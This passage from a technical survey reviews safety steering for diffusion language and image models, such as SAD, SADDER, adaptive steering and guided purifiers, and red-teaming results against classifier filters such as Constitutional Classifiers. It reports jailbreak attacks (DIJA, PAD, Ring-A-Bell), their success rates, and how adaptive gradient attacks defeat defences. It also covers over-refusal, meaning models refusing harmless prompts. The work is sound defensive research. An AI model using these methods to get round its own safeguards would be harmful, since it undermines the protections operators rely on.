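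Einbinder and colleagues' main guarantee concerns unnecessary interventions, meaning cases where the method interrupts an answer that would have ended safely anyway. If a prompt leads to a safe answer with probability $p$, the share of safe answers interrupted is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The proof tracks the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V_t)/V_t$, as the model writes. Among answers that end safely, these odds neither rise nor fall on average. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity of this kind exceeds $k$ times its starting value with probability at most $1/k$. The odds start at $(1-p)/p$ and must exceed $(1-c)/c$ to trigger the filter, which gives the bound.

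For a prompt that is safe 90% of the time and a threshold of 0.3, the bound is about 5%. For a hostile prompt that is safe only 10% of the time, it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. This matters little to the operator, since interrupting a few safe answers to a hostile prompt does little harm. But the bound is evidence of usefulness, not of resistance to attack. It also assumes that the values are exact. When they are estimated, Einbinder and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from a separate set of safe answers.

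The methods also differ in how sensitive they are to errors. If no estimate is wrong by more than 0.1, exponential weighting with $\lambda=5$ can shift at most 24% of the probability to the wrong tokens, while the filter's output can change only if some token's value lies within 0.1 of the threshold. These limits cover only small errors, and an attacker would look for prompts on which the estimate is badly wrong, as in the right-hand column of the table.

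*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage method for changing token scores in models that answer questions about images. The method first runs the model on the real image and on a copy with added noise, then subtracts a multiple of the second set of scores from the first, which favours tokens that depend on what the image shows. A separate model then judges whether the question and image are unsafe together. If it judges them unsafe, the method raises the scores of tokens that typically begin a refusal, and otherwise it lowers them, usually for the first five or so tokens. The aim is to refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. But if a prompt leads the separate model to judge an unsafe request as safe, the main model could become less likely to refuse than it would be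 with no safeguard. This could be worse than fooling an image guide, which usually just stops steering.

### How a text diffusion model writes

Text diffusion models are closer to image generators. In the most common kind, training replaces random tokens with a blank called a mask, and the model learns to predict the missing tokens from the text on both sides. To generate an answer, the model starts with only masks. At each step, it predicts a probability for every possible token at each masked position, fills in some positions, and runs again on the partly completed text. In the basic version, the model never changes a token after filling it in.

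The table of probabilities corresponds to the predicted clean sample, because it is the model's current estimate of the complete answer. A safeguard can edit these probabilities before the sampler fills in any words.

Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, do this with a collection of unsafe texts instead of a classifier. The idea comes from a theorem for image models that Yusuf and Park had proved earlier with other colleagues. Suppose the training data divide cleanly into safe and unsafe texts, and let $u$ be the probability that the partly masked text came from an unsafe one. The model's prediction $m$ is then a mixture of two predictions:

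$$m=(1-u)\,m_{\text{safe}}+u\,m_{\text{unsafe}}$$

Solving for the safe part gives the theorem:

$$m_{\text{safe}}=m+\frac{u}{1-u}\,\big(m-m_{\text{unsafe}}\big)$$

For example, suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.3, its probability in the unsafe texts is 0.7, and $u=0.2$. The correction lowers the word's probability to $0.3+0.25\times(0.3-0.7)=0.2$. Like negative guidance, the formula pushes away from an unwanted prediction, but its push grows with the odds that the text is unsafe.

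The paper's claim to steer towards "provably safe" text rests on this formula. With exact predictions and a complete list of the unsafe training data, the model would write only what it could have learned from the safe data. The method as implemented, called SAD, departs from these conditions in several ways:

- It stores only 500 to 1,000 unsafe texts.
- It replaces the odds $u/(1-u)$, which would require a pass through nearly all the training data, with a measure of similarity to the stored texts multiplied by a constant that the developer chooses.
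- It gives some weight to stored texts that disagree with words already filled in, because the exact formula would soon rule out all of them.
- It steers only during a limited part of the process, usually the beginning.

Yusuf and colleagues say their result is "not a safety certificate". The theorem also assumes that unsafe texts are a small part of the data, but a hostile prompt can make most of what the model would write unsafe. The exact correction then becomes very sensitive to errors in the predictions. At $u=0.99$, it multiplies the difference between the two predictions by 99, so an error of one percentage point in the unsafe prediction would become an error of 99 points.

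### SAD's results

SAD was tested on sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, which tend to draw toxic continuations. It reduced the share of unsafe texts, as judged by Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3, from 38.4% to 32.6% for MDLM, a small model, and from 19.8% to 14.8% for LLaDA, which has 8 billion parameters. These improvements are modest, and the prompts were not designed to defeat SAD.

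The jailbreak tests used models trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. DIJA and PAD are attacks that other researchers designed for text diffusion models. DIJA needs an interface that accepts text already containing masks. The table gives attack success rates (%) on requests from the WildJailbreak collection, without and with SAD.

| Model | Request without a special attack | DIJA | PAD |
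|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Instruct | 4.6 → 4.2 | 59.5 → 57.4 | 45.6 → 29.6 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 5.2 → 3.2 | 64.3 → 62.8 | 43.6 → 29.0 |
| Dream-Instruct | 0.4 → 0.4 | 61.7 → 54.8 | 15.4 → 14.8 |

SAD stopped about a third of the successful PAD attacks on the two LLaDA models but very few of the DIJA attacks. These figures come from the best-performing settings, so an operator who must choose settings in advance may do worse. Both attacks predate SAD, so neither was designed to defeat it.

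A much simpler defence, blocking text to which a language model assigns low probability, did better against DIJA. Without any steering, it reduced DIJA's success rate to between 12% and 14% on all three models, and adding SAD lowered the rate by at most another 1.5 percentage points. DIJA probably produces unusual-looking text, which an attacker could try to disguise.

The effect on refusals is harder to interpret. On requests without a special attack, LLaDA-Instruct refused 87.4% of the time without SAD and 6.6% with it, yet the attack success rate hardly changed. The model may have given irrelevant or confused answers instead of refusing, or it may have declined in words that the automatic refusal judge missed. Yusuf and colleagues warn that their judges may be sensitive to writing style. Having people read the responses could settle which explanation is right.

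### Steering some positions and erasing others

Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models*, change the hidden states rather than the word probabilities. They compute a direction in advance by subtracting the average hidden state for unsafe answers from the average for refusals. During generation, the method adds this direction $v$ at every masked position:

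$$h\leftarrow h+g\,\alpha\,r\,v$$

Here $r$ adjusts for the typical size of the hidden states, $\alpha$ is the strength, and $g$ runs from 0 to 1 according to how harmful the current text appears. The method computes no gradient, but it closely resembles classifier guidance. If a classifier's raw score is a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, the gradient of that score is the same vector everywhere, so guidance with that classifier would also add a fixed direction.

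After the model has written its first block of 32 tokens, a small classifier checks the result. If it detects unsafe content, the method masks the block again, masks 80% of the user's prompt as well, and lets the model rewrite the block with steering on. These are the attack success rates on requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, averaged over two automatic judges:

| Model | Fixed adversarial prefix | Persuasive rewording | DIJA |
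|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 51.2 → 2.4 | 13.6 → 8.1 | 86.4 → 64.1 |
| Dream | 0.7 → 0.7 | 16.8 → 12.7 | 46.5 → 44.5 |

On LLaDA, the fixed prefix nearly stopped working, but DIJA still succeeded almost two thirds of the time. On Dream, the method made little difference to DIJA, and on another collection the success rate rose slightly, from 35.8% to 36.0%.

Removing parts of the method shows where LLaDA's gain against DIJA comes from. On requests from JailbreakBench, the rate was 85.5% for the undefended model and 63.4% with the full method. It was 73.5% without steering, 82.0% without masking the prompt, and 84.0% without the detector, which triggers the masking. Steering therefore helps, but only a little unless the method also masks most of the hostile prompt. Masking 80% of a prompt's words may also make the answer useless to an honest user whom the detector has wrongly flagged, and tests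 of refusal would not detect this problem.

SADDER, a later method introduced in *The Tokens Strike Back* (Yusuf, Shin and colleagues, 2026), combines the two approaches. At each position, it compares the hidden state with the average for harmful answers and the average for safe ones. If the state is closer to the harmful average, SADDER applies SAD's correction to the word probabilities; otherwise it leaves the model's prediction unchanged. The paper proves that the correction is exact when its strength at each position equals the odds that the position is unsafe. As in SAD, the strength used in practice is an approximation without a formal guarantee.

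On RealToxicityPrompts with LLaDA, 38.6% of unsteered continuations were unsafe, compared with 32.4% under SAD and 29.4% under SADDER. On the BeaverTails prompts, SAD did better, at 27.1% against SADDER's 29.9%. Selective steering did less damage to harmless text in both tests. But generating eight unsteered texts and keeping the one with the best reward score reduced the unsafe share to about 19% on both sets, with little or no loss of fluency. This took eight times as many model runs, plus the scoring. The result again resembles the PPLM experiments, where choosing among samples was about as effective as following the gradient. However, choosing among samples brought no improvement on UDLM, a diffusion model that can revise any word at any step.

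### When the judges disagree

*The Tokens Strike Back* also tests several defences on Dream-Instruct with 100 HarmBench requests. One is adapted from an earlier version of Lee and colleagues' method, and another, DiffuGuard, finds and rewrites suspicious parts of the answer. Two classifiers judged every answer. Perplexity measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, so a very high value usually indicates broken language. All columns except perplexity are in per cent.

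| Defence | DIJA, HarmBench judge | DIJA, Llama Guard | DIJA, perplexity | PAD, HarmBench judge | PAD, Llama Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 80.7 | 11.4 | 51.7 | 64.0 |
| SAD | 85.3 | 83.0 | 11.8 | 52.7 | 63.3 |
| SADDER | 77.7 | 81.7 | 12.2 | 52.7 | 66.3 |
| SADDER after a phase of full SAD | 78.7 | 79.7 | 12.2 | 42.7 | 55.0 |
| Earlier Adaptive Steering | 68.0 | 82.3 | 45.9 | 33.3 | 63.3 |
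| DiffuGuard, full repair | 33.3 | 84.0 | 537 | 12.0 | 70.0 |

DiffuGuard is by far the best defence according to the HarmBench judge, but slightly worse than no defence according to Llama Guard. The high perplexity of its output (537) may explain the difference. Much of the text may have been too broken to count as a successful answer, but still contained enough harmful language for Llama Guard to flag it. The same may be true of the adapted Adaptive Steering, to a lesser degree. A defence can thus achieve a low attack success rate by ruining the answers, as with the distorted images in AEGIS's control experiment.

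SADDER after a phase of full SAD was the only defence that clearly reduced PAD's success according to both judges, and it raised perplexity only from 8.5 to 10.4. The reduction was 9 points on the HarmBench judge (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 15.7). No defence clearly reduced DIJA's success according to both judges. SAD alone did not help against either attack, although its original paper reported a gain of 7 points against DIJA on the same model. The two tests used different requests and settings, so SAD's benefit does not seem to carry over reliably from one set of conditions to another.

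### Steering towards fewer refusals

Safety training often makes models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, and developers may want to steer against this. XSTest measures the problem with harmless prompts that sound dangerous and unsafe counterparts. Without a defence, Dream-Instruct refused 55.5% of the harmless prompts. Steering with SADDER after a phase of full SAD reduced this to 17.9%, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to the unsafe prompts from 0% to 6.9%, even without a jailbreak.

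A simplified example shows how the same side effect could weaken resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose a model refuses when an internal signal is above zero. A plainly harmful request gives a signal of 5, and a jailbreak lowers it to 1, so the model still refuses. If steering lowers every signal by 2, the plain request falls to 3 and the model still refuses it, but the jailbreak falls to −1 and succeeds. A developer who tested only plain requests would not detect this weakness. Raising every signal by 2 instead would protect better against jailbreaks, but the model would also refuse a harmless request with an original signal of −1.

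In real models, though, a single signal could not explain why the version of SADDER that refused less also made PAD less successful. Lee and colleagues likewise found that their method lowered Dream's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts from 33% to 24% while making persuasive rewording less effective. Steering can apparently change refusal and the avoidance of harmful content in opposite directions. A developer who steers towards safety therefore needs to test harmless requests, plainly harmful ones and jailbreaks at the same setting, because an improvement on one does not predict the result on the others.

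## Red-teaming results for other classifier-based safeguards

Without a published attack on a gradient-based safety guide, the best available evidence comes from related safeguards that have faced harder tests. The general record is discouraging. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks to overcome most of twelve published language-model defences. Such results are more relevant to guidance the more closely the defence resembles a guided sampler.

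### Attacking a classifier through a diffusion model

The closest parallel is diffusion-based purification, which protects an image classifier from adversarial examples. It adds noise to the image to drown out faint changes, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and gives the cleaned image to the classifier. Its supporters assume that the diffusion model returns only natural images, so the attacker's changes should disappear.

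Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2025), in *DiffBreak*, dispute this assumption. A neural network computes each denoising step, and its output depends on the attacker's image. An attacker with full knowledge of the system can take the gradient of the classifier's error through all the steps and adjust the image until the diffusion model itself produces an image that the classifier misclassifies. Their theorem is that such an attack optimises the whole denoising process. It doesn't establish how successful the attack will be, so the evidence against purification comes mainly from the experiments.

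Kassis and colleagues give two reasons why earlier experiments made purification look much stronger. The first is faulty gradients. Storing every intermediate value takes too much memory, so researchers recompute the values when they need them, but existing programs did this incorrectly. For example, some used slightly different time steps on the backward pass because of rounding. Others averaged over too few random runs, which made the gradient noisy.

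The other reason is that most studies purified the final attack image only once when counting successes. Purification is random, so a single run misses images that would get through if the attacker submitted them several times.

The table gives the percentage of images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. The test used 256 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. In the worst-case columns, an image counts as a failure if the classifier mislabels any of its ten purified copies. In the last column, the system takes the most common label among the copies.

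| Purifier and attack | Worst case, earlier gradients | Worst case, corrected gradients | Majority vote, corrected gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, standard attack | 36.9 | 17.2 | 39.5 |
| DiffPure, DiffHammer | 22.7 | 10.2 | 38.3 |
| GDMP, standard attack | 31.1 | 7.0 | 16.8 |
| GDMP, DiffHammer | 27.5 | 7.8 | 25.4 |

Without an attack, worst-case accuracy is 89.1% for DiffPure and 91.8% for GDMP. The rows for DiffHammer, an earlier attack designed to target purification, give the fairest comparison of gradients because the standard attack also changed slightly between the two runs. Even under the old way of counting, with a single purification, better gradients lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 48.1%, from the 62.1% that other researchers had reported.

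Majority voting protects some images, but a second attack defeated it almost completely. This attack limits the perceptual difference between the original and altered images, not the change to each pixel, so its budget isn't directly comparable to a per-pixel limit. It reduced accuracy to 3.1% for DiffPure and 0.4% for GDMP. An adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure was only 0.8% accurate, which weakens the case that adversarial training alone would make a guide robust to unfamiliar attacks.

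### The purifier that works by guidance

MimicDiffusion, another purifier, resembles safety steering more closely. It generates a new image from pure noise and uses the incoming image only as guidance, so an attacker can influence the result only through the guidance term. A proper attack has to differentiate a gradient, which requires second derivatives. Differentiating through text-embedding steering also involves second derivatives.

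Standard software doesn't compute these second derivatives unless a programmer requests them, and according to Kassis and colleagues, the original evaluation of MimicDiffusion never included them. That evaluation reported 92.7% and 92.3% accuracy under attack for two classifiers. With the missing term restored, worst-case accuracy was 2.7% and 4.3%. The new test was also stricter, because it checked 128 copies of each image and counted a single misclassified copy as a failure, so an image that fools the classifier 5% of the time would almost certainly fail. Majority voting removes most of this effect, and accuracy under it was 25.8% and 27.7%, still about 65 points below the original figures.

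For image generators, the worst-case count is the more realistic one, since the operator can't outvote a forbidden picture with the safe ones.

A safety guide wouldn't necessarily fail in the same way. An attacker of a purifier can set every pixel and succeeds with any wrong label, whereas a user of a hosted image generator controls only the prompt and needs a particular kind of picture. But the purifier's attacker must keep the image looking almost unchanged, while a prompt can be worded in any way. The success rates therefore don't transfer, but the warning about testing still applies. Researchers could mistake a weak guide for a strong one if they attack a guided sampler without second derivatives or judge only one image per prompt.

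### Filters that people were paid to break

Constitutional Classifiers are filters that Anthropic developed for its language model, Claude. One classifier reads the user's prompt and another reads the answer while the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained them on examples that language models wrote from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The rules concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

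The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and described its architecture to them. About 183 actively took part, for an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Participants could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. None of the 113 submitted reports described an attack that got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. No participant got fully detailed answers to more than six, even when all of their reports were combined.

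This standard is much easier for the defence to meet than the one that matters for images, where a single forbidden picture may count as a failure. Judged on single questions, the prototype failed often, with more than 30 reports answering the easiest question in at least half the detail. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were less useful than their grades suggest, because attackers had learned to exploit the grading.

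The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it too cautious to use. A later version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Those attacks came from a prepared collection, so this result is weaker evidence than the human test.

Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results of a week-long public test of a protected model. Together, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

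The conditions favoured the attackers in two ways. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone trying to use the information couldn't find out so easily. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas an operator could normally investigate suspicious users and update the filters.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that using separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer can miss harmful answers that look harmless without the prompt. They replaced the pair with one classifier that reads both together. To reduce computation, they later added a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of activations the protected model has already computed. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to the larger classifier.

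They again paid people to attack each system. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the system to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Per thousand queries | Relative computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
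| Joint classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small, then large joint classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then large joint classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system without finding a universal jailbreak. It clearly uses much less compute, but finding only one vulnerability does not establish that it is also more robust. At the separate classifiers' rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the questions and payments changed during the testing.

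Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. But their own version of the older design refused only 0.073%, so the new architecture can't account for most of the drop.

According to a footnote, nobody in the paid programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The number of vulnerabilities that a programme finds is therefore a minimum, even after hundreds of thousands of attempts. There is much less evidence that CGCE and STG are robust, because they have been tested on only hundreds or a few thousand attack prompts, mostly or entirely from published methods.

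### Filters on image generators

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues, 2025) tested filters for image generators on human-labelled prompts and pictures. Selected results, given as percentages, show how widely the filters differ.

| Filter | Reads | Unsafe items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Prompt | 15.6 | 1.6 |
| OpenAI moderation service | Prompt | 43.8 | 0.1 |
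| GPT-4o-mini | Prompt | 84.0 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | Prompt | 90.8 | 54.8 |
| Q16 | Image | 41.0 | 6.4 |
| Multihead Detector | Image | 53.5 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4o | Image | 86.4 | 2.9 |

Q16's low score matters for the evidence on steering because several of those studies used it to identify unsafe images. If it misses more than half of them, a defence that scores well on Q16 may still let many through. Its miss rate in those studies could be lower, though, because the test images included content such as political disinformation, which Q16 may detect less well than violence.

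The labelling also raised doubts about I2P, a collection of user prompts used in many of the earlier tests. Human annotators classed 36.3% of its prompts as safe or irrelevant and another 35.1% as copyright problems. They put only 2.6% in the sexual category, compared with 17.7% in the original labels. I2P is therefore a poor model of people who openly ask for forbidden content. The images could still be harmful, because an innocent prompt can lead to a nude picture, which is partly why I2P exists.

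Jin and colleagues then put a GPT-4o-mini prompt filter before the generator and the Multihead Detector after it. They ran five published attacks on several image models, using 400 forbidden requests. As many as 58.5% of the attack prompts got past both filters, but at most 8.25% also produced an image that a person confirmed as harmful. Prompts that looked harmless enough to pass mostly produced harmless images. SafeGuider's developers found the same trade-off when they attacked their own defence.

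Ring-A-Bell's prompts usually succeed on an unguided model, but at most 0.75% of them got past both filters here. Jin and colleagues explain that a language model easily detects the random tokens in these prompts. A fairly simple filter can therefore stop Ring-A-Bell too, which is another reason not to infer much from a guide's success against it.

The true rates of harm may be somewhat higher. The supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench* defines a human-verified success as one that GPT-4o also judged harmful, so any harmful image that GPT-4o missed is excluded. The low rates also involve a trade-off, since GPT-4o-mini wrongly flagged about one harmless prompt in seven.

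### How a guide differs from a filter

Nobody in these studies compared a guide and a filter that used the same classifier, so most of the comparison has to be inference.

A classifier used as a filter can block an output, but one used for guidance always returns an image. This probably helps attackers, who can learn from images that come close to their goal. The grader in Anthropic's public challenge gave attackers a similar advantage by showing them which attempts had worked. For honest users, however, guidance is better than filtering, because they still get an image after a false alarm.

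A filter also blocks everything its classifier detects. A guide may detect nudity in a picture and still fail to remove it, so it should usually let through more unsafe pictures than a filter using the same classifier. There can be exceptions, because steering may make a picture safer when a filter would have passed it unchanged.

A filter accepts or rejects an image, while ordinary classifier guidance changes it by degrees. Gradual steering helps the defender with borderline images, but not with those the classifier confidently misjudges. It may also be easier than a hard threshold for an attacker with full access to study. CGCE and STG differ less from filters because they steer only above a threshold.

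An image filter classifies the finished picture, while an image guide has to work from the prompt, a noisy image or a blurred preview. Anthropic's 2025 answer filter also works from unfinished output, predicting after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful. Unlike a guide, it ends the answer as soon as one score exceeds the threshold, so an attacker must stay below the threshold at every token. A guide that detects something at one step must still produce the right correction, and the sampler may undo that correction later.

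A guide can also help the attacker. Suppose the prompt asks for nudity and the guide fails to detect nudity in some unusual style. The prompt steers the generator towards nudity, while the guide steers it towards pictures that the guide scores as safe. A nude in the undetected style would satisfy both, so guidance can move the picture towards that style. A filter doesn't change the picture, so the attacker has to find the style without such help. This follows from the mathematics of guidance with an imperfect classifier, but how often it happens with real safety guides is unknown.

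### Combining a guide with a filter

An operator could steer every picture and then run a filter on the result. The chance of delivering an unsafe one would be

$$P(\text{unsafe after steering})\times P(\text{filter passes}\mid\text{unsafe after steering})$$

The second factor determines how much the filter helps. Suppose steering leaves 5% of attempts unsafe and the filter normally misses 10% of unsafe pictures. If the two fail independently, 0.5% of attempts produce an unsafe picture that gets through. If the filter is the same classifier that did the steering, it may miss far more than 10% of these pictures, because steering has pushed them towards a safe score. In the worst case it misses all of them and the rate stays at 5%.

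The same classifier can still help when it flags a prompt but steering fails. If CGCE had refused flagged prompts, it could have stopped the successful prompts that its detector apparently caught, but it would also have refused the harmless captions flagged by mistake.

None of the experiments described so far combined a gradient-based guide with a separate filter under attack, so the evidence on whether safeguards fail independently comes from other pairs. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-teamers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. The attack success rate was 14% for a model with only its safety training, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with an answer classifier as well. The second filter stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the first. One would also need the success rate with the answer classifier alone to tell whether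 the two filters failed independently.

Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 red-team exchanges, the scores from the linear probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than the scores from two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with a classifier also let fewer attacks through than combining the two classifiers did. They chose the combination weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which probably makes every combination look somewhat better than it is.

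The probe and the classifier were trained on much the same examples, so the difference presumably comes from their inputs. The probe uses the protected model's internal activations, while the classifier uses the text. By analogy, a guide that works inside the image generator might pair well with a filter that checks only the finished image. This is a guess, though, and a filter trained separately from the guide would be safer.

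### What operators are known to use

According to the supplement to *JailbreakDiffBench*, online services such as DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, have adopted prompt filters because they take few resources to run. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals by running their final system on a month of real Claude traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026.

It is unclear whether any public service uses a classifier's gradient to steer its output towards safety. Operators have practical reasons to prefer filters, since gradient steering can take a lot of extra memory, while Anthropic's probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues list feeding classifier signals directly into the model's sampling as future work, so their system filters Claude's answers without steering them.
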